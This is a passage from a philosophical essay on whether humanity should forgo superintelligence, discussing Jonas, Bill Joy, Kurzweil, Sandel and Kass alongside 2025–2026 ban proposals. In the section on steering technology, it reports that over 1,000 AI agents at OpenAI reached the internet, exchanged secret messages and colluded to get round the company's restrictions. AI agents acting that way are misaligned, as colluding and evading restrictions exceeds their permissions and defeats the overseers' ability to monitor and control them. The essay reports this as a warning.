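The second is that a machine without interests can still be dangerous, as a torpedo is. Henriques likewise notes that Yudkowsky's warnings don't require AI to be conscious. So Jonas's view of machines gives us no reason to think that superintelligence would be safe. It only makes extinction by a superintelligence look worse, because nothing of value would take our place.

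### Who would enforce the imperative

Jonas doubted that democracies would look after the distant future, because elected governments answer to people alive now and "the non-existent has no lobby". In the 1979 book he wondered whether a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny might cope better with an ecological crisis, and whether rulers might have to deceive people into making sacrifices.

Critics including the historian Richard Wolin and the political scientist Kerry Whiteside have objected to this side of the book. Whiteside thinks authoritarian rule follows from Jonas's premises, because most people find the science hard and won't restrain themselves voluntarily. Dinneen replies that Jonas describes tyranny to frighten his readers into acting while they are still free to choose, which would make the description another use of the heuristics of fear. Franzini Tibaldeo also takes the remarks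 as a provocation.

Jonas may have been doing that in part, but he also wrote that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". Someone who only wanted to warn against compulsion would have left out the second half.

The problem would be serious for a permanent ban on superintelligence. The moratorium that Henriques defends includes tracking every advanced chip sold and, as a last resort, bombing forbidden data centres. A permanent ban would need such powers for as long as anyone could build superintelligence. And Jonas wanted to preserve people's capacity for responsibility, which they don't exercise when a government forces or tricks them into behaving well. This doesn't refute the imperative, though, since elected governments could also try to follow it by treaty.

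### Against utopia

Jonas took communism seriously partly because he thought it could inspire people to live frugally. What he rejected was its promise of a perfect society. Boyer (2014), in *The Ethics of Hans Jonas against (Marxist) Utopia*, quotes his preface, which warns that technological progress already tends towards utopia and that Marxism makes utopia an explicit goal. His main target was the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, whose *The Principle of Hope* treats human beings as "not yet" what they could be. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Bloch* calls this an ontology of the unfinished.)

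Jonas answers that genuine human beings already exist and always have. People in every age have been capable of greatness and of cruelty, and he thinks this ambiguity is part of being human, not a fault for some future society to correct. If it were a fault, everyone who has lived so far would be an incomplete human being, and a government might feel entitled to sacrifice people to produce complete ones. He later admitted that he had been too harsh on Bloch, whose philosophy he had feared political movements would exploit.

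This is a good reply to Bostrom's view that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe, however long and peacefully people went on living on Earth. Jonas could say that these people would fall in love, raise children and argue about justice, and would not be waiting for anything. It seems odd to call such a future a catastrophe.

They may still have missed something very good. Bostrom's comparison with children applies here too, since a child is already fully human and would still lose a lot by never growing up. Humanity can likewise be complete as it is and still be worse off than it might have been. Jonas would need a further argument to show that superintelligence has nothing important to add.

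He comes closest to one when he discusses longer lives. He argues that if people stopped dying, they would have to stop having children, and the world would lose the curiosity of those who see it for the first time. He is right that much longer lives would leave few children in a stable population. If eight billion people lived to 80, about 100 million babies would be born each year. If they lived for 1,400 years, there would be fewer than six million, and only about one person in eighty would be under 18. A society like that might well be duller than ours, but a population that spread to other planets could keep growing and have both long lives and plenty of children. Jonas also said that he was raising a question and not passing judgement, in spite of his "noticeable bias".

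His other argument concerns humanity's essence, which the wager rule protects along with its existence. Writing about drugs and electrodes that control behaviour, he sets aside consent and side effects and still thinks we lose some of our dignity as responsible people when we use an impersonal mechanism to get round a human problem. Even a safe superintelligence could replace human responsibility in this way on an enormous scale, settling our quarrels, bringing up our children and deciding our laws more wisely than we do. Parents hope their child will one day manage without them, but people in such a machine's care might never become independent.

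This objection applies even if superintelligence is safe, but only to some uses of it. Jonas approved of doctors relieving the symptoms of mental patients, and a superintelligence that designed medicines and left politics to us would take away little of our responsibility. If we could rely on people to use it only in that way, his objection would not be a reason against building it.

Jonas wanted guarded progress to continue, though he opposed the race, and he also never says that the present state of things is as good as any other. His firmest claim is that we have a duty to make sure there are responsible human beings in the future, and no comparable duty to make their lives as good as possible. So in his view, a generation that chose never to build superintelligence, and kept humanity going without it, would have done nothing wrong. Its members might still die of diseases that a safe superintelligence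 would have cured, and his argument does not show that this would be no loss.

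## Bill Joy and the case for relinquishment

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for *Wired* magazine, Bill Joy proposed that people give up certain lines of research because he considered the knowledge itself too dangerous. He called this relinquishment. Joy is an American computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems and helped create the Java programming language. His proposal was more specific than Jonas's imperative, which doesn't specify which research governments should stop.

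Joy dated his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent robots. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction. He now worked out that by 2030 computers could be powerful enough to run one, and realised that he might be building the tools for "the technology that may replace our species".

### How the new technologies differ from the bomb

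Joy feared three technologies: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs rare materials, secret information and large facilities, and the bomb explodes only once. An engineered virus can copy itself, and Joy expected that a small group would one day be able to make one without rare materials, needing only the knowledge to do it. He also noted that governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit, which made them harder to stop.

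Superintelligence fits this description only in part. Companies are racing to build it, and a thief could copy a finished model like any other file. But training the most capable models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, so for now knowledge alone is far from enough to build one. In this respect AI is closer to enriched uranium than to a virus, which makes a ban easier to enforce. That advantage will shrink if researchers find much cheaper ways to train models.

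Joy also quotes a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which he found in one of Kurzweil's books. Kaczynski predicts that people will hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Eventually society will be so complicated that switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy considered Kaczynski a murderer but saw some merit in his reasoning. The worry applies even if the machines never rebel. A superintelligence that always gave good advice might make people dependent on it even faster.

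### Why Joy thought defences would fail

One alternative to giving up a dangerous technology is to build a defence against it. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet to destroy runaway replicators. Joy replied that it might attack the living things it was supposed to protect, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought defences against all three technologies would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

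He doesn't show that this is true of every defence. A vaccine can protect people from a virus without threatening anyone. The argument works better against Bostrom's hope that a superintelligence would protect us from other dangerous technologies, because a superintelligence could itself kill everyone.

If defences fail and nobody can take back an idea once it has spread, the only safe time to stop is before anyone makes the discovery. Joy thought the risk was high enough to justify stopping that early. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that humanity has at least a 30% chance of going extinct, and noted that Kurzweil, an optimist, gave us only a "better than even chance" of surviving.

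### What Joy thought people would give up

Joy acknowledges that relinquishment could mean giving up benefits. He accepts that the three technologies could cure most diseases and lengthen our lives, and he thinks rice engineered to contain vitamin A is probably a good thing.

Joy's humility comes largely from engineering, where he had spent twenty years trying and failing to make computers reliable. He supposes that his grandmother, a nurse who opposed the overuse of antibiotics, would have thought it arrogant to design a "replacement species" when we have so much trouble making simple things work. Joy is partly criticizing the builders' character, as Carla does with the minister who wants the dam. But his main point is that arrogant people build things badly, which is a reason for precaution.

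Joy comes closer to a claim about value when he writes that our material needs have a limit, and that living almost forever "may not be the most desirable utopia". He prefers an ideal of fraternity, in which people find happiness in the happiness of others. But someone could prefer fraternity to long life and still want both. Joy also says that our new powers would trouble him much less if humanity had gained more wisdom over the past few thousand years. His reason for stopping the research could therefore lapse one day, though he set no date or condition for resuming it.

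### Biological weapons

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment is the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy explains that these weapons take enormous effort to develop, but that other countries and terrorists could then copy them easily, so Americans would be safer if their own scientists never did the work. The Biological Weapons Convention, agreed in 1972, bans such weapons worldwide.

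The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest known biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The convention did not provide for routine inspections. Joy wrote in 2000 that relinquishing the new technologies would take "a verification regime similar to that for biological weapons", but no such regime existed. Negotiators were drafting one at the time, and the United States rejected their draft the following year.

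Soviet cheating doesn't show that Nixon was wrong. The United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, so it lost little by giving up germs. A community that gives up cars likewise gets most of what it wants whatever its neighbours drive. But if any superintelligence would kill everyone, Americans gain no safety by renouncing it while another country builds one. If it would instead give its owner enormous power, governments will be far more tempted to cheat than they were with anthrax. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The precedent therefore supports a treaty with strict inspections much better than it supports one country stopping alone.

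Joy expected inspections to be hard. He thought the difficulty would depend on how easily inspectors could tell forbidden work from permitted work, and that companies would resist giving up their secrets. He also wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, but in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he objected to giving up whole fields. He thought nanotechnology was the result of a long trend towards smaller devices, with many separate projects working towards them for different reasons, so there was no single effort to halt. He also argued that a broad ban would deny treatments to millions of people with cancer and drive research underground, where terrorists might be the only experts left.

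He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Scientists would continue developing nanotechnology but never build a device that could copy itself in the natural environment. They could also design replicators that had to get their instructions from a secure central computer, which could withhold them.

Fine-grained relinquishment works best when engineers can remove the dangerous feature and keep the useful ones. A medical nanorobot, for example, can be useful without being able to reproduce in the wild. This is harder with superintelligence, because the same general intelligence would make it both dangerous and so useful. But someone could accept Kurzweil's approach and still forgo superintelligence if narrower AI could supply most of the benefits.

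Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but defences improved, and he put the damage at well under a thousandth of the benefit of computers. He added that people would respond much more vigorously to a replicator that could kill. His argument assumes that people survive the early attacks and learn from them, which would be impossible if the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone.

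The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. In the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he argues that we can't say whether cars have been good for society even after decades of driving them, so we can hardly judge technologies that don't exist yet. But Joy only needs to judge whether a technology will kill everyone, and we can be sure that cars won't without knowing whether they have done more good than harm.

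### Whether societies can steer technology

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought Joy had overlooked people's role in shaping technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they recalled that forecasters in the 1950s had expected a nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators and worried neighbours greatly slowed the industry's growth. Their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), adds that experts in 1974 predicted 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when there were about 100.

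This is a good objection to Joy's remark that we have "no plan, no control, no brakes", but a weak one to relinquishment, because it shows that people can hold back a profitable technology. Brown and Duguid partly accept this. They say that Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, helped to prevent it by warning people, and they see Joy as giving a similar warning.

They also argued that self-copying machines would depend on special environments, which people could control, and that laboratories would catch accidents because scientists constantly check each other's work. They were confident partly because the robots of 2000 could barely learn. In their view, artificial life would remain a metaphor until it could do things like join a union or pass a law.

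AI has changed a great deal since then. In September 2026, Sanders's Senate office reported in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. One wrote, "We should obey collective." OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A superintelligence would also depend on data centres and electricity, but unlike a virus, it could plan how to keep them.

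### Current proposals for a ban

The best-known call for relinquishment today is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released in October 2025. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text, which would keep superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. According to the institute's newsletter, the signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement calls for a ban, unlike a 2023 open letter that requested a temporary pause.

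Joy's relinquishment has no such conditions. It also covers more, since he wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge in several fields, while the Statement concerns one product and its supporters hope other AI tools will help people flourish. The two approaches conflict over research. Scientists can't reach a consensus that superintelligence is safe without learning much about how to build and control it, and some of that knowledge would make it easier for others to build it carelessly. Joy would have left such knowledge alone. Supporters of the Statement have to let some of the research continue, or the conditions for lifting the ban could never be met.

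Yudkowsky and Soares called for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they don't share Joy's doubts about technological progress. On the book's website, in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they complain that governments regulate medicines, housing and nuclear power too heavily. They would let people keep today's chatbots, make exceptions for supervised medical AI, and encourage faster progress in fields that can't wipe us out. They don't deny that superintelligence would have valuable benefits if people found a safe way to get them.

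The proposal closest to Joy's is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, though a later Congress could repeal the law, and offenders would face up to 20 years in prison. It would pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and direct the government to seek a ban abroad.

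*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also ban more than superintelligence. Sanders and Casar define the term to include systems that only match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models arguably qualify. People would lose much more by giving up everything this definition covers than by giving up only what Bostrom calls superintelligence, and they would lose some of the narrower AI that might make giving up superintelligence bearable. Casar says he still wants AI to produce medical breakthroughs. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

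By early December, members of Congress had put forward three other major bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none would ban superintelligence outright. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let officials limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities. Most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

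Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since developers would have to meet a condition before passing each threshold. But they could continue once they met it, whereas Joy wanted people to stop.

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are also debating whether to stop. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many of them no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, though these models are not yet superintelligences. Some would keep such models inside the company, while others would stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Joy's argument also favours stopping training, because by the time a company decides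 not to release a model, its researchers already know how to make it.

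## Michael Sandel: giftedness and the drive to mastery

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, thinks the wish to control everything does harm even when nobody makes the terrible mistakes Joy feared from arrogant engineers. He developed this view in *The Case Against Perfection*, an essay and book about athletes, parents and genes. A superintelligence could give people far more control than any gene therapy, so his objection might apply to it more strongly.

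### The objections Sandel sets aside

Sandel rejects a common objection to designer babies, which is that parents who choose a child's genes take away her freedom. On this view, parents who pick genes for musical talent, for example, push their child towards music. Sandel replies that no child chooses her own genes, so leaving them to chance gives her no more choice. He adds that a concern for children's freedom doesn't explain why we feel uneasy about adults who alter their own muscles or memories.

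Sandel doesn't think fairness is the main problem either. Some athletes have always had better genes than others, and we don't call sport unfair because of it. If a gene therapy were safe and available to everybody, the differences it created would be no less fair than natural ones. Giving growth hormone to healthy short children might start an arms race, but the government could pay for poor children's treatment and tax parents who bought extra height. Sandel still asks whether we want to live in a society where parents feel compelled to make healthy children taller.

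Others object that enhancement undermines effort. If a baseball player hits seventy home runs with the help of steroids, we start to admire his pharmacist instead of him. Sandel takes this seriously, but he worries more about "hyperagency", an ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our purposes. He thinks this ambition, which he also calls the drive to mastery, makes us lose sight of the giftedness of life. People who appreciate giftedness recognise that their talents are not wholly their own doing, and that they may not use everything in the world however they like.

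### Athletes and children

The baseball player Pete Rose had no great natural gifts and succeeded through grit, while Joe DiMaggio made the game look effortless. Sandel asks which of them would disappoint us more if we learned both had taken drugs. Some would say Rose, because drugs are a way to win without striving. Sandel answers that sport is about excellence, which consists partly in displaying gifts the athlete did nothing to earn. Nobody thinks a mediocre player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves a bigger contract.

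His other main example is parenthood. We choose our friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but we don't choose our children, and Sandel thinks this teaches parents what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". May distinguishes accepting love, which affirms the child as she is, from transforming love, which seeks to make her life better. Parents who only accept a child will end up neglecting her, and parents who only try to transform her will badger her and finally reject her.

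Sandel therefore does not object to piano lessons or to medicine, which he thinks honours nature by letting a child's natural capacities flourish. He objects when transforming love crowds out accepting love. Defenders of enhancement point out that genetic improvement resembles hiring tutors and sending children to tennis camp. Sandel agrees, and concludes that something is wrong with how many ambitious parents already raise their children. His position is consistent, but it makes mastery a matter of degree, and he gives no test for how much is too much.

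Sandel expects humility, freedom from blame and solidarity to suffer if people can design their children. Parents would be less humble because they would no longer have to live with what they didn't choose. People could be blamed for more, so a coach who now criticises a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day criticise him for being too short. Solidarity would weaken because successful people would have less reason to share with others if they no longer owed their talents to luck.

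Hannah Arendt had expressed a similar idea about human life as a whole in the prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958). She began with the Soviet launch of Sputnik the year before and the relief some people felt at a first step towards escaping the earth. She saw the same wish to escape in attempts to create life in a test tube and to extend lives beyond a hundred years. In her view, people were rebelling against human existence, "a free gift from nowhere (secularly speaking)", and wanted to exchange it for something they had made themselves. Sandel doesn't mention her in the 2004 essay. Arendt did not say that the exchange would be wrong, but called it a political question that scientists could not settle for everyone else.

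### Kahane's objections

In *Mastery Without Mystery* (2011), the philosopher Guy Kahane objects that Sandel confuses mastery with wilfulness, the refusal to accept any limit on one's own will. A spoiled child is wilful, but someone who masters a craft has to accept how the world works, and someone who uses that mastery to do good is serving a standard they didn't invent. Parents who choose genes to give their child a good life are therefore not imposing an arbitrary will on her. Kahane says that if they wanted to do that, they would pick her traits at random, much as happens in natural reproduction.

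This defends the parents' motives well, but Sandel was not mainly concerned with selfish parents. A mother who schedules every hour of her son's day may care only about his welfare, and he may still want her to stop.

Kahane also examines what "unbidden" means. A sunrise is unbidden even though we can predict it, because nobody controls it. If a speaker cancels at the last moment, the event is unbidden for the organisers but not for the speaker. Something is *absolutely* unbidden only if no agent is responsible for it. If God exists, nothing is absolutely unbidden, because God is ultimately responsible for everything. The Moravian Church once drew lots to decide whether couples should marry, because its members believed that God decided the result.

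Kahane argues that the wholly unbidden exists only if God does not, but that without God, leaving something to chance when we could improve it suggests that we don't care about it. He suspects that Sandel's real concern is the religious idea that people should keep to their place in a cosmic order.

Sandel's argument doesn't require God to have chosen a child's traits. Parents can learn humility from their son's stubbornness because they didn't choose it themselves. But this shows only that we can learn something from chance, not how much of life we should leave to it. Kahane points out that we could leave more to chance by choosing spouses by lottery, or by making everyone use contraception that fails at random. Nobody wants this, so Sandel needs a reason to think the present amount of chance is about right, or his preference will look like status quo bias.

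Kahane's last objection is that banning a technology to preserve the unbidden is an attempt to control the future, which is itself a kind of mastery. He says this "comes close to being self-defeating", since only complete passivity would fully respect the unbidden. He adds that opponents of enhancement may really be afraid of losing control.

The charge that this argument defeats itself is weaker than it sounds. Rangers in a national park can, without paradox, control visitors so that the forest can grow on its own. Sandel also wants a balance between accepting and transforming, not complete passivity. But the objection has more force against a permanent ban on superintelligence, because enforcing it would require a great deal of control in the name of humility.

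Kahane's suspicion about motives also fits many people who want to stop superintelligence today. Supporters of the Future of Life Institute's statement want proof that scientists can build it "controllably", so they want more mastery. It isn't hubris to want control over something that might kill you. But this reason for a ban is the same as that of Dev, the engineer who feared that the dam would burst, and it doesn't draw on Sandel's argument.

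### Gifts without a giver

Even Kass, who shares Sandel's doubts about enhancement, pointed out that nature's gifts include smallpox and malaria, so knowing that nature gave us something doesn't tell us whether to keep it. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2011), in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*, replies that Kass has confused what is given with what is a gift. A gift is good for its recipient, who had no right to it and ought to look after it. By this definition, a healthy body is a gift and malaria is not, though both are given.

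The bioethicist Arthur Caplan objected that gifts need a giver and that nature can't be one. Hauskeller answers that people are often grateful to be alive, or for their children's health, without being grateful to anybody. He thinks this kind of gratitude is more basic than the kind we feel towards other people, and that it makes us generous. Many blood donors have received nothing from the strangers they help, but they feel life has treated them better than they deserved. If he is right, a society that lost its sense of giftedness might also lose some of its willingness to help.

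The philosopher Frances Kamm argued that a bad motive can make someone a worse person without making their actions wrong. Hauskeller thinks she misread Sandel, who objects that enhancement is unwise, not that it is immoral. The drive to mastery can dominate a society whatever its members' motives are, and their lives will be worse as a result.

This reading brings Sandel's argument closer to Anna's claim about value and further from Carla's complaint about character. If losing our sense of giftedness makes our lives worse, we can weigh that loss against the benefits of superintelligence. Hauskeller suspects that people would lose more from enhancement than they gained, but he doesn't try to measure the losses or the gains, and cures for most diseases would be a very large gain.

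His distinction also makes the argument narrower. If only good things are gifts, giftedness is no reason to keep malaria, or to oppose a superintelligence that ended malaria and left the good things alone. Hauskeller's best reply is Voltaire's saying that the better is the enemy of the good. Bostrom imagines a posthuman who listens to music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". Hauskeller finds this sad, because it treats Mozart as great only until something better comes along. On that view, the posthuman's music would also disappoint him once he heard something better.

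That is a good warning about restless people, but we can accept better things without despising what we had before, just as someone who loves Bach can still enjoy a lullaby.

### From designing a child to building a machine

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Can the Giftedness Argument be Salvaged?* (2013) defines hyperagency as a state in which almost every aspect of a person's life, including their own nature and desires, is open to choice. It then presents Sandel's argument in three steps: enhancement produces hyperagency, hyperagency makes us lose our appreciation of giftedness, and this loss is bad for us. We can substitute superintelligence for enhancement and check each step.

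Much of Sandel's evidence doesn't apply to superintelligence. A drug changes what an athlete's performance means, but people don't admire a sprinter less because motorcycles are faster. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, and people still follow the human champions. On Sandel's own account, this is because we admire the display of human gifts.

The parenthood case doesn't fit well either. A company that trains an AI shapes much of its character, but toolmakers don't owe their tools accepting love. If a superintelligence had a mind that mattered morally, its makers might owe it something like parental care, but accepting whatever values it happened to have could be disastrous. In any case, developers train a model and then find out what it does, rather than choosing its traits one by one, and safety researchers would prefer that less of the result were unbidden.

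The claim about hyperagency, however, is more plausible for superintelligence than it was for genetic enhancement. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that even a world full of enhancements would leave enough beyond our control for us to keep feeling that life is a gift. Kahane likewise doubted that parents would ever be able to select for intelligence, and called human powers "embarrassingly feeble". A superintelligence that did what people asked might greatly increase those powers. It could help people redesign their children, their moods and perhaps the climate. Other people's choices would still limit what each person could do, but people would control much of what we now attribute to luck.

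Sandel approves of healing, so he wouldn't object if people used a superintelligence only to cure diseases. He objects to what they might do with it next, and his argument is therefore a much better reason to limit how people use a superintelligence than to never build one.

It is less clear that control destroys gratitude. Contraception greatly increased people's mastery over whether and when they have children, and parents don't obviously value their children less as a result. Hauskeller rightly says that what matters is whether we remain inclined to feel that life is a gift, not whether we still have occasions to. But neither he nor Sandel gives much evidence about how that inclination changes as people gain power.

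Of Sandel's worries, the one about blame applies best to superintelligence. If a superintelligence could prevent almost any misfortune, every misfortune that still happened would result from a decision. The family of a drowned fisherman could ask why nobody had calmed the storm. Jonas feared that machines would take responsibility away from us, whereas Sandel's argument suggests that people who kept control of a superintelligence might have more responsibility than they could bear.

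### A mind that nobody controls

A superintelligence that obeyed people would complete the project of mastery, at least for whoever gave the orders. One that nobody could control might end that project, because people would again live alongside something they hadn't fully designed and couldn't command, as their ancestors lived with the weather. Sandel says it is a blessing to see ourselves as creatures of nature, God or fortune, because we are then not wholly responsible for the way we are. A kind superintelligence that ran the world might relieve us of some responsibility in the same way.

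Calling this humility would be odd, since people would have brought it about by the most ambitious act in their history. In Kahane's terms, events would be unbidden for us but not absolutely unbidden, because the machine would have chosen them. For example, a farmer might be as helpless as ever against a drought, but the machine would be responsible for it.

Sandel's argument is awkward to use against superintelligence because the charge of mastery is strongest when people keep control, which is the clearest version of the safe case. The charge weakens as people lose control of the machine, but by then most people would have a more urgent reason to object.

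The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this tension seriously in *On green* (2024). He borrows a colour scheme from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which green stands for nature, tradition and letting things be. He thinks many people who worry about AI fail to see the value of green, even though they fear that AI will violate it by overrunning the world like an invasive species. They usually propose more control, in better hands, as the remedy.

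Carlsmith tries to say what green adds to more familiar reasons for restraint. We might leave a forest alone because we don't understand it, because other creatures have rights in it, or because we are too weak to change it. He thinks green also includes something beyond these reasons, which he calls respect. He feels it would be wrong to casually cut down an ancient redwood for lumber, though he doesn't think the tree is conscious and finds it strained to say that it has rights. He admits that he can't explain this feeling clearly and that it might not survive reflection.

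He is more confident that we enjoy things we don't control. Love, conversation and dancing with a partner all depend on someone who can surprise us. He asks what love would be if you could design your lover, and worries that a future with too much control would lose some of these joys. This loss would come from people having too much power, whereas most discussions of AI risk are about people having too little.

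This part of Sandel's argument holds up best, because it doesn't depend on a cosmic order or a theory of gifts. But Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should give up superintelligence. He doubts that such losses could stop a good future from being far better than the present, and he thinks "the wrong sort of green could lead us catastrophically astray". Yudkowsky wrote a story in which wizards defend the balance of nature while poor people starve, and Carlsmith agrees that reverence can be an excuse for not helping. He also notes that people can always choose to keep some things wild. In Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, the wizard Ogion could turn the rain away, but he lets it fall on him. People with a superintelligence could do the same, though it may be hard to enjoy getting wet when they could stop the rain at any moment.

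### Solidarity and work

Sandel's argument about solidarity starts with insurance, where healthy people share the cost of other people's illnesses partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. If a genetic test could predict everyone's health, those with good prospects would leave the pool, and premiums would rise sharply for the rest. A superintelligence could probably make such predictions much better than any test. Governments could require everybody to stay in the pool, but voters would have to support that, and Sandel fears that they won't if they think their good fortune is their own doing.

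Superintelligence might have the opposite effect to enhancement on how people see talent. If a machine did almost all valuable work, few people could believe they had earned their wealth by being clever. Their wealth would look more like a windfall, which is a reason to share it, though the machine's owners may disagree. Tom De Luca, in Commonweal's *The Coming Hyper-Meritocracy* (2026), predicts that AI will strengthen the elite's favourite justification for inequality.

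When Sandel himself discusses AI, he talks about work and democracy. The Center for Humane Technology's *Is AI Productivity Worth Our Humanity?* (2025) introduces a podcast in which he argues that even if AI brings great abundance, we still have to ask what happens to people's dignity when nobody needs their labour. Arendt likewise feared in 1958 that automation might produce a society of labourers without labour.

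In *Reclaiming Democracy From the Market* (Sandel and Acemoglu, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu suggests that a basic income or shares in technology companies would not by themselves make up for losing work. Sandel had explained earlier in the conversation that work is a way to contribute to the common good and be respected for it. He calls a fair distribution of this respect "contributive justice". On this view, redistributing money through taxes and benefits can't make people feel needed.

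This objection applies even if superintelligence is safe and everybody is rich. Sandel wants developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, but that is hard to do with a machine better than every worker at nearly everything. People could still contribute in ways that depend on who they are, as parents, friends and neighbours do. A retired nurse who looks after her grandchildren is useful even if a machine could do it more skilfully. Whether billions of people could get enough respect from such roles is uncertain, since most societies have given more respect to paid work.

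In the interview, Sandel says the direction of technology is a matter of choice, and that citizens should take back from venture capitalists "the power to decide what technology is for". He doesn't propose banning any kind of AI. Citizens who debated the matter properly might vote never to build a superintelligence, or they might vote to build one and use it to cure their children's diseases.

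## Leon Kass: moral repugnance as evidence

People debating superintelligence might feel strongly that building it is wrong without being able to explain why. Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who taught at the University of Chicago, thought such a feeling could be good evidence. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), which expanded his 1997 magazine essay, he argued for a ban on human cloning. He was writing about human reproduction rather than AI.

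### What Kass claims and what he concedes

People called the idea of cloning a person "grotesque" and "revolting", but most of them couldn't say why. Kass calls this reaction repugnance, a strong moral revulsion that a person may be unable to justify by argument. He points out that we trust it in other cases, such as sex between a father and his consenting adult daughter, though hardly anyone could fully explain what is wrong with it. Most people would be just as horrified if the couple were infertile, so the risk of disease in their children doesn't fully account for the reaction. Kass concludes that being unable to explain our horror doesn't by itself make it suspect, and that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom".

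Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them, though he thinks this is not always for the better. He claims only that widespread revulsion is *prima facie* evidence of a violation, which in law means evidence that stands unless somebody rebuts it. But he places the whole burden of proof on people who think the revulsion is mere timidity or superstition.

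Kass then tries to put part of the revulsion into words. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb, so even testing whether cloning works on people would mean experimenting on children. A clone would also grow up with genes that somebody had already lived with, and people would compare the two. Defenders of cloning answer that a clone of Mel Gibson would not be Mel Gibson. Kass asks why they then insist on getting the donor's consent. But a man could object to being cloned without thinking the clone would be him, just as he could object to a stranger copying his face.

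Kass's two deepest objections to cloning are that it turns having a child into manufacture and that it is despotic. A couple who have a child in the ordinary way pass on what they are and accept whichever child arrives, while cloners decide what the child will be, and so stand above it as a craftsman stands above a chair. Kass thinks this is despotic even when the parents are kind, because they are trying to control another person's future.

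### Mary Midgley's more careful defence

The British philosopher Mary Midgley defended such feelings more cautiously in *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), an article about the "yuk factor" in people's responses to biotechnology. She argued that repugnance sometimes turns out to rest on legitimate objections, which people can spell out, weigh, and accept or reject, given time. She thought it was a mistake to dismiss the reaction at the outset as "mere feeling".

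Suppose a mother feels uneasy about a new babysitter. She realises it is because he asked whether the neighbours would be away that evening, then learns that he asked because he wanted to park in their drive. Midgley's approach lets her drop the worry, because she has found the reason behind it and the reason was a bad one. Kass would allow that her unease might still be a response to a real problem that she hadn't put into words.

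Midgley's version is easier to defend because other people can check the reasons once someone has stated them. But it doesn't specify how long to keep looking for reasons. People repelled by superintelligence have had only a few years to work out why, and some good objections may take longer to find.

### When a feeling raises the probability of wrongdoing

Nobody can do without moral feelings altogether. The economist Bryan Caplan, who discussed Kass's essay for Econlib (2009), holds that moral theories should begin with simple concrete cases. We judge such cases largely by how they strike us, so the question is how much a particular feeling should change our minds.

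A feeling is evidence that an act is wrong if people are more likely to have it about wrong acts than about innocent ones. In terms of odds,

odds of wrongness after the feeling = odds before × (chance of the feeling if the act is wrong ÷ chance of the feeling if it is innocent).

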